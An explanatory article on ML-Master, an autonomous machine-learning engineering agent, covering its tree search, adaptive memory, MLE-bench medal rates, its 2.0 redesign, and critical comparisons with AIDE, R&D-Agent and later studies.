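# ML-Master: Shanghai Jiao Tong University's machine-learning engineering agent and its MLE-bench results

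## What ML-Master is and how it works

ML-Master is an autonomous agent for machine-learning engineering. It takes a dataset and a description of what to predict, writes a program that trains a model, runs the program, reads the result and tries to improve on it until time runs out. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Artificial Intelligence, including Siheng Chen and the mathematician Weinan E, released it in June 2025. In the group's own tests, it won medals in 29.3% of the competitions in MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of such agents, and a redesigned ML-Master 2.0 reached 56.4% that December.

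The group calls its larger aim "AI-for-AI", or AI4AI, which means using AI to design, train and deploy AI systems. In *ML-Master*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen in three stages. AI first assists human researchers, then leads the work with human help, and finally carries out whole research projects autonomously, from the hypothesis to the validation of a new algorithm. In mid-2025 they thought the field was probably moving from the first stage to the second. They compare the whole progression to the step from AlphaGo, a Go program that learned first from human games, to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. ML-Master's own job is narrower, because people choose the problem, collect the data and set the scoring rule before it starts.

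An agent of this kind combines a base model with a scaffold. The base model is the language model that reasons and writes code, and the scaffold is the program that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for trying solutions. ML-Master is a scaffold. Its developers did not train their own language model and used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for plans and code. OpenAI's GPT-4o handles evaluation and feedback, according to the project's code page, sjtu-sai-agents' *ML-Master* (2025).

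### Kaggle and MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning contests. An organiser publishes data and a metric, entrants submit predictions for a test set with hidden answers, and a leaderboard ranks them. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 finished contests into *MLE-bench*, an offline test for agents. They started from 5,673 completed contests, dropped the ones Kaggle's users had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to modern practice. The chosen tasks include predicting how fast mRNA vaccines degrade and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

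Chan and colleagues also graded each contest by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They rated 22 contests low complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). Running all 75 once, at 24 hours each, takes 1,800 GPU hours, so they suggest that groups without the resources for the full set run only the 22 low-complexity contests, called MLE-bench Lite.

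An agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on the contest's private leaderboard, the ranking that is less prone to overfitting by entrants. Kaggle's thresholds depend on the size of the field:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 places |
| 250–999 | top 100 places | top 50 places | top 10 places + 0.2% of teams |
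| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 places + 0.2% of teams |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, an agent therefore has to place 200th or better for bronze and 14th or better for gold. With 80 teams, 32nd place is enough for bronze. The headline figure, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that earn any medal. This is a demanding measure, since by Chan and colleagues' count only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. The comparison with people is only approximate. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private after a contest ends, and in those cases the benchmark uses a new test set, usually a tenth of the original training data. The agents also have newer tools than many of the original entrants had.

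MLE-bench gives agents a tool that checks whether a submission file has the right format but doesn't score it. To compare solutions, an agent has to hold back some of its training data and measure performance on that. It uses this validation score to guide its search, but its medal depends on a hidden test score. The rules also forbid the agent from looking up published solutions, and its predictions must come from a model it has trained rather than from its own knowledge.

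In Chan and colleagues' first results with GPT-4o as the base model, a scaffold called AIDE won medals in 8.7% of contests, OpenHands in 4.4% and MLAB in 0.8%. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, raised AIDE's rate to 16.9%. Since changing either the scaffold or the base model can roughly double a score, it is hard to attribute a result to the scaffold when both have changed.

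### The argument behind the design

Liu and colleagues start from the view that a good human engineer tries something, thinks about the result, and uses it to choose the next trial. They argue that search without reasoning wastes runs on aimless trial and error, and that reasoning stagnates without new trials because it has only old knowledge to work on. In their view, the earlier research agents AI Scientist, SELA and Dolphin make too little use of reasoning models, while AIDE and Agent Laboratory search inefficiently or too narrowly.

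Hours of search produce a great deal of code, logs and error messages. Liu and colleagues say that too long a history overwhelms a reasoning model, making it hallucinate and give unreliable output, though they assume this and do not measure it. Chan and colleagues had seen a simpler form of the problem with MLAB, which often opened files thousands of lines long and so filled its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. To avoid overwhelming the model, ML-Master searches widely but passes it only a small selection of the findings at each step. The paper calls this selection "adaptive memory".

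### The search, step by step

ML-Master keeps its attempts in a tree. Each node is one candidate solution, with its code and its result, and each link is the change that led from one solution to the next. The root stands for the task before any solution exists. Three actions make the tree grow:

- Draft writes a first runnable solution from scratch.
- Debug looks for errors in a solution's code and corrects them.
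- Improve takes working code and changes the data preparation, the model architecture or the optimisation.

ML-Master's scaffold chooses each action based on the state of the node, and the language model then writes the content of that step. If the node holds no solution, ML-Master drafts one. If the solution has a bug and the repair limit has not been reached, ML-Master debugs it. If the solution works but there is still room for progress, ML-Master improves it.

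Choosing the node is harder, and here the group adapted Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from Go programs. It divides its tries between options that have done well and options it has hardly tried. Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree, at every level to the child with the highest "upper confidence bound for trees", until it reaches a leaf or a node that can still take new children. The formula is

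UCT = Q/N + C · √(ln N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to the child, Q is the total reward from those visits and N_parent is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the child's average reward. The second is a bonus for neglect: it is large when the parent has had many visits and the child few. The constant C sets the weight of that bonus, and Liu and colleagues do not report the value they used.

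In an invented example, C = 1 and a parent has 5 visits. Child A has had 4 of them and a total reward of 6, so its average is 1.5, its bonus is about 0.63, and its score is about 2.13. Child B has had 1 visit and a reward of 1, so its average is only 1, but its bonus of about 1.27 raises its score to about 2.27, and the search tries B next. If that trial's reward is 1, B's score drops to about 1.95 while A's is now about 2.17, so the search returns to A. If the reward is 2, B's score rises to about 2.45 and the search continues with B.

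Once the search selects a node, the model writes a plan and code for the applicable action, and ML-Master runs the code. Evaluating a node requires a training run, which takes far longer than a Go program needs to judge a position, so the rule for choosing which nodes to visit matters a good deal.

The reward for the new node is −1 if the solution is defective. Otherwise it is the sum of three parts, each worth one point or nothing:

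- a quality reward, if the solution beats the best validation score of the whole search so far;
- a debugging reward, if it removes a fault that its parent had;
- a structural reward, if it completes an improvement process, meaning that the stopping condition for improvements has been met.

In the backpropagation step, ML-Master then adds the reward to Q and one visit to N for every node on the path back to the root. A result deep in the tree therefore changes how likely ML-Master is to select the nodes above it.

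These rewards are coarse. The quality reward doesn't depend on the size of a gain, so a solution that beats the record in the fourth decimal place earns the same point as one that halves the error. A working solution that falls just short of the record earns no quality point, the same as a poor one. Since the record only rises, the point is also easier to win early in a run than late. A branch loses one point for a bug and regains it for the repair, so its total is unchanged after using two visits. The structural reward is the oddest of the three. Liu and colleagues write that improvement ends when no further progress is possible, which, read literally, means a branch earns a point when it can no longer improve.

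ML-Master also closes nodes that are no longer productive. After each Improve action, it compares the new score with the best score among the node's ancestors, and a relative gain below 0.001 counts as a failure. The group set the tolerance at 3 failures, and the node closes when the count exceeds that. The formula in the paper counts all failures at a node, but the description of the settings refers to consecutive ones. Unlike the quality reward, this threshold depends on the size of the gain, so a new best score can earn a point and still count as a failure if the gain is very small. Repairs have two limits. A sequence of Debug actions ends at a depth of 3, which apparently lets the search look elsewhere, and a node closes permanently once more than 20 Debug actions in a row have led to it.

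Three workers run this search in parallel. They first expand the root together to produce the initial drafts. Once the root has all its children, each worker takes one of those with the highest UCT values and searches below it without waiting for the others. A worker that finishes a branch returns to the root and takes the best child that no other worker is exploring. This keeps workers from duplicating each other's branches and lets the search develop a promising draft before it exhausts a weaker one.

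### The adaptive memory

ML-Master's search selects which node to work on next, and its memory supplies the information the model uses there. Liu and colleagues build this memory from two kinds of material, insights and execution feedback. The insights come from the long trace the model produces each time it reasons about a node. ML-Master extracts the main analytical points, the patterns the model noticed, its debugging strategies and its ideas for improvement. The paper lists these categories but does not describe the extraction procedure. The execution feedback consists of the validation score, the logs and any error messages.

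For a new step, the memory holds insights and feedback from the parent node, which comes directly before the new one on the same branch, and from sibling nodes at the same depth in parallel branches. The parent is included so that each step builds on the last, and the siblings are included for contrast. Suppose a parent node holds an image classifier that overfits, and two siblings have already tried a smaller network and heavier data augmentation. With the siblings' notes and scores in view, the model has a reason to try something else, or to use the augmentation if it worked. Without them, three workers calling the same base model on the same task could easily keep arriving at the same idea.

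The formal definition of the memory includes only the parent and the same-depth siblings, which leaves out most of the tree, although a caption in the paper refers to memories from "all explored branches". A lesson from a grandparent can reach the model only if the parent's notes include it, and a lesson from a distant branch at another depth may never reach it. The group deliberately accepts this limit to keep the context short.

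ML-Master writes the memory into the "think" section of DeepSeek-R1's output, where the model works through the problem before giving its answer. Background material would normally go into the instructions that precede the output. Putting the memory in the think section is meant to make the model continue reasoning from these notes as if they were its own earlier thoughts. Liu and colleagues call this "steerable reasoning" and expect it to reduce hallucination and repetition.

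Steerable reasoning only works if an outside program can write into the model's think section. For closed models such as GPT-5, sjtu-sai-agents tell users to turn it off and warn of "some performance loss", but give no figure. An ML-Master run on a closed model therefore tests a somewhat different agent.

### What it shares with AIDE and R&D-Agent

Much of this structure comes from AIDE, the strongest scaffold in OpenAI's original tests, and the ML-Master team acknowledges that AIDE's code inspired parts of its own. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) had already described a tree of solutions that grows by drafting, debugging and improving. ML-Master mainly changes how the next node is chosen. AIDE follows a fixed rule, which *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) sets out in detail. AIDE first writes a set number of drafts, then decides at random whether to debug or to improve.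 To debug, it picks a random broken solution at the end of a branch, within a depth limit. To improve, it always takes the working solution with the best score.

This policy is greedy, and Jiang and colleagues concede that it can get stuck on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better. ML-Master's neglect bonus directly addresses this problem. In the example above, if A's branch held the best score, AIDE would keep returning to it whenever it chose to improve a solution, while ML-Master would turn to B. The drawback is that ML-Master's UCT formula uses only the reward points, while AIDE ranks working solutions by their actual validation scores. ML-Master converts even a large lead in score into a single point, so the formula doesn't take the size of the lead into account.

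ML-Master and AIDE handle memory more similarly than the ML-Master paper suggests. In a comparison table, Liu and colleagues mark AIDE as having no adaptive memory and call its reasoning "uncontrollable". But instead of its full history, AIDE gives the model a summary of earlier attempts, with their scores, settings and debugging hints. Jiang and colleagues justify this with much the same concern about oversized prompts. The differences are that ML-Master selects what to include by position in the tree, adds extracts from the model's earlier reasoning, and places the result in the think section.

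Microsoft's R&D-Agent, which held the best published score before ML-Master, works differently. It splits the work between a Researcher, which proposes ideas based on earlier scores, and a Developer, which turns them into code and uses error logs to fix it (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *R&D-Agent*). The two roles can use different base models; in one set-up, o3 did the research and GPT-4.1 the coding. To save time, the Developer debugs on a small sample of the data before running anything on the full set.

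R&D-Agent follows several separate lines of work, which its designers call traces, instead of a tree, and merges them at the end. In the experiment Yang and colleagues describe, two traces had up to 11 hours each, the second with access to the first's history and failures, and the agent spent the last two hours combining the code and ideas of both. ML-Master has no merging step. Every node in its tree descends from a single parent, so if one branch finds a good way to prepare the data and another finds a good model, the two can be combined only if the memory passes one branch's notes to the other and the model uses them.

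## What the authors' own tests found

In June 2025 Liu and colleagues ran ML-Master on all 75 MLE-bench competitions three times, with different random seeds. ML-Master used DeepSeek-R1 as its base model, and each attempt had 12 hours, 36 virtual CPU cores and one Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU). The medal rate averaged 29.3%, or 22 of the 75 competitions, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. These figures imply that the three runs won 21, 22 and 23 medals.

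The standard error covers only the variation between runs on the same competitions. A different set of 75 competitions could easily have changed the medal rate by five percentage points in either direction, although this matters less when comparing two agents on the same set.

| Agent and base model | Low | Medium | High | All | Competitions out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 20.2% | 24.4% | 29.3% | 22 |
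| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 48.2% | 8.9% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 16.8 |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% | 12.7 |
| AIDE, DeepSeek-R1 (one run) | 27.3% | 7.9% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 11 |

ML-Master won medals in about five more competitions than R&D-Agent and about nine more than AIDE with o1-preview. Nearly all of its lead over R&D-Agent comes from the 38 medium-complexity competitions, where ML-Master averaged 7.7 medals and R&D-Agent 3.4. The two agents were level on the 22 low-complexity competitions. Liu and colleagues stress that ML-Master more than doubled the previous best rate on medium-complexity tasks, though this is a gain of about four competitions.

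### How much of the lead comes from the design

The o1-preview results come from MLE-bench's published scores, so the base model, machine and time limit all differ from ML-Master's. In the closest thing the paper has to a control, Liu and colleagues ran AIDE themselves with the same version of DeepSeek-R1 that ML-Master used. AIDE won 11 medals, half of ML-Master's total. It did slightly worse with DeepSeek-R1 than with o1-preview, so a better base model probably doesn't explain ML-Master's lead over the o1-preview agents.

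The group ran this version of AIDE only once, for lack of time and resources. But the 11-medal gap is far larger than the spread between ML-Master's own runs, so one unlucky run probably can't explain all of it. Some of the gap comes from reliability, since ML-Master produced a valid submission in 70 competitions and AIDE in 59. ML-Master also won medals with a larger share of its valid submissions, 31% compared with 19% for AIDE.

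The bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of search and memory. ML-Master also runs three workers at once, while AIDE tries one solution at a time. An agent that tries more solutions in 12 hours has more chances to find a good one, whatever its search rule. Running ML-Master with a single worker would have shown how much the extra workers helped.

Researchers usually measure how much each part of a system contributes with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. The paper, which Liu and colleagues posted on 19 June 2025, has none, though they promise to add them in an updated version. The project news on their code page runs to January 2026 and doesn't mention such an update. By then the group had moved on to ML-Master 2.0.

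A graph in the paper plots the best solution ML-Master has found so far, which improves steadily over the 12 hours. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that its exploration and reasoning work, but the best solution so far cannot get worse, so a random search would also produce a rising line.

### Half the time, and better than most people

Liu and colleagues advertise ML-Master as "2x Faster" on their project page, and in the paper they say it needs less computation than earlier methods. ML-Master's 12 hours are half the 24 that Chan and colleagues recommend for MLE-bench and that the rival agents used. However, the recommended machine has an Nvidia A10 with 24 GB of memory, which is slower than the A100 that ML-Master used. If an A100 trains a given model twice as fast as an A10, 12 hours on the A100 allow as much training as 24 hours on the A10, and if it is more than twice as fast,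 they allow more.

ML-Master had less main memory than its rivals. Three of its agents shared 512 GB, about 170 GB each, while the recommended machine has 440 GB. This may be why Liu and colleagues call their set-up slightly inferior overall. The hours also leave out the computation used by the base model, which three workers call in parallel. So although ML-Master finished in half the time, it didn't necessarily use half the computation.

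Liu and colleagues also write that ML-Master "exceeds most human machine learning researchers" on specific tasks. Their own figures show how many tasks that covers. On average, ML-Master

- won a medal in 22 competitions, 13 of them gold;
- beat the median entrant without a medal in about 12;
- made a valid submission but did not beat the median in about 36;
- made no valid submission in 5.

ML-Master therefore beat most entrants in 44.9% of the competitions. The claim holds for those competitions, but not for a typical task in the benchmark. Kaggle entrants are also not a sample of machine-learning researchers, since anyone can enter and many do so to learn.

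### The three memory levels of ML-Master 2.0

*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesigned agent, ML-Master 2.0, which drops the rule-based tree search and works in phases. It first gets a simple program running, then writes a research plan with several directions and a few concrete suggestions for each. It carries out the suggestions in parallel, debugging as it goes. Once all are done, it reviews the results and writes the next plan, repeating the cycle until time runs out.

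The memory has three levels, on the model of the caches in a computer, which keep the data in current use close to the processor and the rest further away:

- Experience is the raw record of the current phase: code changes, error messages and scores. This level also keeps the record of the first working program and every research plan so far.
- Knowledge consists of summaries of finished phases, with judgements such as "this feature is harmful" and the reasons for them.
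- Wisdom consists of lessons from other tasks, such as reliable model templates, ways of preparing data and good starting values for settings.

At the start of a task, a language model writes a short description of it, and ML-Master 2.0 converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each stored lesson has an embedding of the task it came from. ML-Master 2.0 compares the new embedding with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and adds every lesson that scores above a set threshold to the first prompt.

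During a phase, the model's context contains the raw record of that phase's attempts. When the phase ends, a language model condenses the attempts into one summary, and ML-Master 2.0 replaces the raw record with this summary in the context for later phases. When the whole task ends, a language model condenses the plans, summaries and final code into a lesson for future tasks. Unlike in the first version, a finding from any finished phase can reach all later phases if the summary includes it.

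*EvoMaster*, a later paper by Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), follows the agent through a contest to identify about 32,000 plant species from photographs of dried specimens. The agent retrieved lessons from an earlier contest on plant seedlings, which were to use a pretrained network and give rare classes extra weight, and built a working baseline with them. It then found that enlarging the images from 224 to 384 pixels a side raised the validation score by 0.031, while two strong forms of image augmentation lowered it. The agent recorded both results in its phase summary, and its final solution used the larger images without those augmentations.

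ML-Master 2.0 started its MLE-bench test with a store of lessons that the group had built from 407 other Kaggle competitions, none of them in MLE-bench. The agent therefore couldn't reuse a lesson from the contest it was entering, but it could still draw on lessons from similar contests, as the plant example shows. People also learn this way, and applying such lessons is a real ability. However, the result measures the agent together with its preparation, which the 24-hour limit doesn't include.

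Zhu and colleagues also measured how much context the summaries save. In a contest to predict which Reddit users' requests for a free pizza will succeed, the longest prompt shrank from more than 200,000 tokens to about 70,000, and the agent won a medal in its fourth phase. The medal is weak evidence because, according to Chan and colleagues, one field in the data reveals the answer. They list the contest among MLE-bench's known faults and recommend dropping it. In the *EvoMaster* paper, the group showcases the same contest, credits the medal to features based on the timing of requests, and doesn't mention the faulty field.

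### From 29.3% to 56.4%

ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56.4% of the competitions, or about 42, up from 22 for the first version. The standard error was 2.5 points over three runs. These runs varied more than the first version's, and the reported figures imply totals of 40, 41 and 46 medals. The medal rate was 75.8% on low-complexity competitions, 50.9% on medium and 42.2% on high. More than half of the extra medals came from the medium group. ML-Master 2.0 also beat the median entrant in 63.1% of competitions.

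Gold medals rose only slightly, from 13 to between 14 and 15, while silver medals rose from about 6 to 19 and bronze from about 3 to 8. The redesigned agent won medals in many more contests, but it was only slightly more likely to match the best entrants.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's ability to accumulate and reuse experience. The two versions differ in much more than that:

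| | Base model | Time limit | GPU | Memory per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench's recommendation | any | 24 hours | one A10 | 440 GB |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 hours | one A100 | about 170 GB |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours | two RTX 4090s | about 250 GB |

The new base model came out almost a year after DeepSeek-R1, and changing only the base model had nearly doubled AIDE's score in OpenAI's first tests. The time limit also doubled, the agent could train on two GPUs at once, and the search procedure changed. Running the original ML-Master with the new base model, time limit and hardware would show how much the redesign added, but the paper's comparison includes only the original's old score with DeepSeek-R1.

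Unlike the first paper, this one does have an ablation. Zhu and colleagues removed each level of memory in turn and ran each variant once on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite:

| Variant | Valid submissions | Above median | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ML-Master 2.0 | 21 | 18 | 16 (72.7%) |
| Without phase summaries | 21 | 18 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Without cross-task lessons | 21 | 16 | 12 (54.5%) |
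| Without experience | 12 | 8 | 5 (22.7%) |

Removing the experience level caused the biggest drop, but this result is the least informative about memory. Without that level, the agent can't refine its code in response to results and has no finished phases to summarise, so the drop mostly shows that an agent does badly without trial and error.

Both ML-Master papers are based on the idea that long histories overwhelm a model. The variant without summaries is a better test of this, because it keeps everything in the prompt in raw form. It won three fewer medals but had just as many valid submissions and results above the median. If the difference is real, long prompts mainly hurt the final improvements that turn a decent solution into a medal-winning one.

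Each variant was run only once, so differences of three or four contests may be due to chance. If two equally good agents got different results on exactly four contests, there would be a one in eight chance that the same agent did better on all four.

The cross-task lessons may matter most. Without them, ML-Master 2.0 won 12 medals on MLE-bench Lite, little more than the first version's average of 10.7, despite a newer base model, twice the time and a second GPU. This suggests that most of the improvement on Lite came from the preparation on other Kaggle contests. But only 6 of the 20 extra medals came from Lite contests. The other 14 came from medium- and high-complexity contests, which the ablation did not include. A better base model or more training time could matter more there.

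### The same workflow with GPT-5.4

ML-Master 2.0 runs on EvoMaster, the group's general framework for building scientific agents. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used EvoMaster to compare the ML-Master 2.0 workflow with other agents on MLE-bench Lite, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the base model. Each contest had a 24-hour limit, and the ML-Master workflow had two RTX 4090 GPUs. It was allowed up to 20 planning rounds, each with three directions and two suggestions per direction, for a maximum of 120 suggestions.

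This workflow won medals in 75.8% of the contests, or 16.7 out of 22. OpenHands and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, each won medals in 9 (40.9%), and OpenClaw, an open-source general assistant, won medals in 4. All but OpenClaw made a valid submission every time, so ML-Master did better than Codex and OpenHands because its solutions were better. It also spent more on the base model, at $8.18 per contest compared with $5.99 for Codex and $4.28 for OpenHands.

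The agents in this test all used the same base model, so the main doubt about comparing the two ML-Master versions doesn't apply. A gap of nearly eight contests out of 22 is good evidence that a specialised scaffold helps on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence for ML-Master's own design, because two other specialised agents, R&D-Agent and MLE-STAR, each scored 68.2%, or 15 contests. Most of the advantage over general coding agents seems to come from having some procedure for machine-learning contests, and ML-Master's procedure adds fewer than two medals.

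Even this small margin is uncertain, because some of the figures may come from older runs. Zhu and colleagues state that all the agents used GPT-5.4, but three scores in their table are identical to earlier Lite scores on Chan and colleagues' leaderboard, where R&D-Agent used GPT-5, MLE-STAR used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the ML-Master workflow used DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. With only 22 contests, one match could easily be chance, but three are harder to explain that way.

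They also tried the workflow with two other base models. It won 17 medals with GLM-5.2, at $2.62 per contest, and 16 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at $0.57. The choice among strong models from 2026 therefore seems to make little difference to the medal count on the easiest third of MLE-bench, though harder contests might separate them more. The result also does not show how the workflow would have done with DeepSeek-R1.

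Zhu and colleagues don't state outright whether the agent used its stored lessons in the Lite comparison, but it probably did. They report a retrieval threshold of 0.7 for the default ML-Master 2.0 configuration, which matters only if there are lessons to retrieve. The agent also retrieved lessons in the same paper's plant-species example, though that contest is not part of MLE-bench Lite. If the lessons were available, ML-Master had a form of preparation that Codex and OpenHands lacked. The lessons accounted for four medals in the earlier ablation, which would be about half of the gap here.

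The group ran the test itself, which matters more for the set-up than for the grading, because MLE-bench's own script compares each submission with the hidden answers. The group designed ML-Master 2.0 for contests of this kind, and its workflow keeps planning new experiments until it reaches its limit. A general coding agent can use up to 24 hours but may stop as soon as it has a reasonable submission. A team that wanted to get the most out of Codex might tell it to keep going, or give it the same lessons. Other groups can now try this, because sjtu-sai-agents' *EvoMaster* (2026) has included the code of ML-Master 2.0 since 23 March 2026.

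## What other groups' experiments and results show

Since mid-2025, other groups have tested how much exploration and memory help agents like ML-Master by changing one component of an agent and keeping the rest fixed. None of them tested ML-Master itself, so their results are only indirect evidence about its design.

### Tree search against greedy search

The experiment most similar to ML-Master's comes from Meta and also used DeepSeek-R1. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into a search policy, which picks the solution to work on next, and a set of operators, the prompts and procedures that draft, debug or improve solutions. They ran their agents on MLE-bench Lite for 24 hours with one Nvidia H200 GPU. They repeated each contest 20 times in the main DeepSeek-R1 runs, compared with three times for ML-Master.

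They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with MCTS. The medal rate barely changed whether the exploration constant C was 0, 0.25 or 0.75. Evolutionary search, which keeps a population of solutions and recombines the better ones, didn't help either.

Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators that prompt the model for simple ideas early and more elaborate ones later. The model gets notes only from sibling attempts when it drafts or improves a solution, and the whole chain of earlier repairs when it debugs. With greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to MCTS then raised it to 47.7%, a gain of about half a contest out of 22. In longer runs of up to 90 hours, the greedy version ended up ahead, with a peak of about 53%, while the MCTS version began to get worse after about 50 hours.

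If this carries over to ML-Master, its search formula contributed less than the material it gives the model at each step. However, Toledo and colleagues' version of MCTS averages the validation scores in each branch, while ML-Master's counts reward points.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks outside Kaggle, such as improving a published method for privacy or continual learning. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had 100 experiments per task. The AI Scientist v2, an elaborate tree-search agent, did best, with an average improvement of 0.193, where 1 is the full range of the task's metric. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, reached 0.192. Toledo and colleagues' MCTS agent came last.

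Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well when many small changes help, and that broader search does better when few do. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stalls, and it beat the other six agents. ML-Master has a related rule that closes a node after repeated attempts to improve it fail. But the evidence on exploration isn't consistent even within this benchmark. On the first version, *FML-bench* (2025), which had eight tasks, agents that explored broadly did better.

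The best result for tree search comes from Google. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, describe an agent whose MCTS takes training time into account. The reward for a solution is

R = G · (t/L)^−0.07

where G is its validation score, rescaled so that the worst solution so far has 0 and the best has 1, t is its running time and L is the time limit. A program that runs for one hour therefore earns about 10% more than an equally accurate one that runs for four. On MLE-bench Lite this search did better than both greedy search and the same MCTS without the time term. With the time term, 19.5% of the solutions MARS tried improved on its best so far, compared with 16.1% without it, though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain this difference.

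ML-Master's reward doesn't depend on time or on the size of a gain, so the MARS result supports changing the reward more than it shows that the current one works.

The newest of these studies, from EPFL and Apple, again found little difference between search methods. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested an agent using the model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench contests. They compared having the agent build on its latest solution, its best one, one chosen by a rule much like ML-Master's, or start afresh each time. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, between the ML-Master-like rule and starting afresh, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. The search formula therefore seems unlikely to explain much of ML-Master's 11-contest lead over AIDE.

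### Memory and parallel workers

Experiments on whether memory helps these agents have produced conflicting results. Removing AIDE's memory hardly changed its medal rate in tests by Toledo and colleagues, but when Chen and colleagues removed MARS's memory, its medal rate fell sharply. This may be because AIDE passes on a summary of earlier attempts, while MARS compares each new solution with the best one so far and writes a lesson about which change made the difference.

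In MARS, 63% of the lessons the model cited about improving solutions came from a different branch of the tree. ML-Master's narrower memory could miss many such lessons, while ML-Master 2.0's phase summaries are closer to MARS's approach.

ML-Master's lead may also come partly from its three parallel workers. A second Meta paper, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that extra workers need to share what they find. The researchers gave eight workers one GPU each. When the workers started every solution from scratch, they improved quickly but levelled off at the performance a single worker with evolutionary search eventually reached. They went well beyond that level when they built on each other's solutions.

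ML-Master's workers share a search tree and one GPU. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three parallel agents on one machine and got a medal rate of 52.4% on 14 harder contests, compared with 55.7% for a single agent. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so three workers may perform about as well as one under these conditions. DeepSeek-R1, which can't run code while it is thinking, might still gain more from parallel workers.

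### Separating the base model from the scaffold

Chen and colleagues also ran two older scaffolds on all 75 contests with the same models, machine and 24-hour limit as MARS:

| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo (Toledo and colleagues' agent) | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |

AIDE, a scaffold from 2024, scored slightly higher with Gemini 3 Pro than ML-Master did in 2025, but AIDE had twice the time and the difference is only about two contests. The newer model raised AIDE's score by about seven contests, while replacing AIDE with MARS raised the score by about 18. MARS with the older model also beat AIDE with the newer one. MARS's developers ran the comparison and may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others, but a gap this large is hard to explain by tuning alone.

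For ML-Master's own base model, results from several groups allow a rough comparison on MLE-bench Lite. All the agents in this table used DeepSeek-R1:

| Agent | Who ran it | Medal rate on Lite |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Liu and colleagues, one run | 27.3% |
| AIDE | Toledo and colleagues | 39.8% |
| AIRA-dojo, greedy | Toledo and colleagues | 45.5% |
| AIRA-dojo, MCTS | Toledo and colleagues | 47.7% |
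| ML-Master | Liu and colleagues | 48.5% |
| InternAgent | its developers | 62.1% |

AIDE did much better when Toledo and colleagues at Meta ran it than in the ML-Master group's single run. Against Meta's result, ML-Master's lead over AIDE on MLE-bench Lite shrinks from 21 points to 9, or about two contests. But Meta gave AIDE 24 hours on an H200, while ML-Master had 12 hours on a slower A100, so the lead might be larger with equal resources.

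InternAgent is the most informative rival because it used the same base model as ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1, and had the same 12-hour limit. In September 2025 it won medals in 36.4% of all 75 contests, about five more contests than ML-Master. Roughly three of the extra medals came from low-complexity contests, two from medium ones and none from high ones. ML-Master's design therefore fell well short of the best results possible with DeepSeek-R1 in 12 hours.

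Newer models may need much less of a scaffold. In the original ML-Master, the model only writes code and the scaffold runs it, whereas a coding agent can open files, run commands and fix its own errors within one session. Brilliantov and colleagues found that giving the model an environment where it could work this way helped more than any other change they tried. They then ran a single session for 24 hours, with a few simple tools and a short prompt to continue whenever the model stopped. With GLM 5.2, this baseline won medals in 62.5% of 30 contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four published scaffolds they tested.

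That appears to conflict with the ML-Master group's GPT-5.4 test, in which its workflow won nearly eight more contests out of 22 than Codex. The prompt to continue may partly explain this, since Codex may have stopped early in the GPT-5.4 test. The two tests also used different contests and models, and Brilliantov and colleagues did not run either version of ML-Master.

Weaker models still seem to benefit from more structure. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, the tree-search scaffold MLEvolve did better than the single session, but the difference was not statistically clear. *MLExpert* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model, Nex-N2.5-mini, which won medals in 47.0% of the Lite contests in a specialised scaffold and 36.4% in Claude Code, a general coding agent. ML-Master may have helped DeepSeek-R1 more than the same design would help a strong model from late 2026.

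### The gap between validation and test scores

Agents pick their final submission by validation score, which is noisy. Among 50 solutions of similar quality, the one that scores best likely happened to suit the data the agent held back. Toledo and colleagues estimate that choosing the final solution by its hidden test score would raise medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, or seven to ten contests on the full benchmark. In AIDE's runs, validation scores kept rising over 24 hours while the true medal rate levelled off and dipped slightly.

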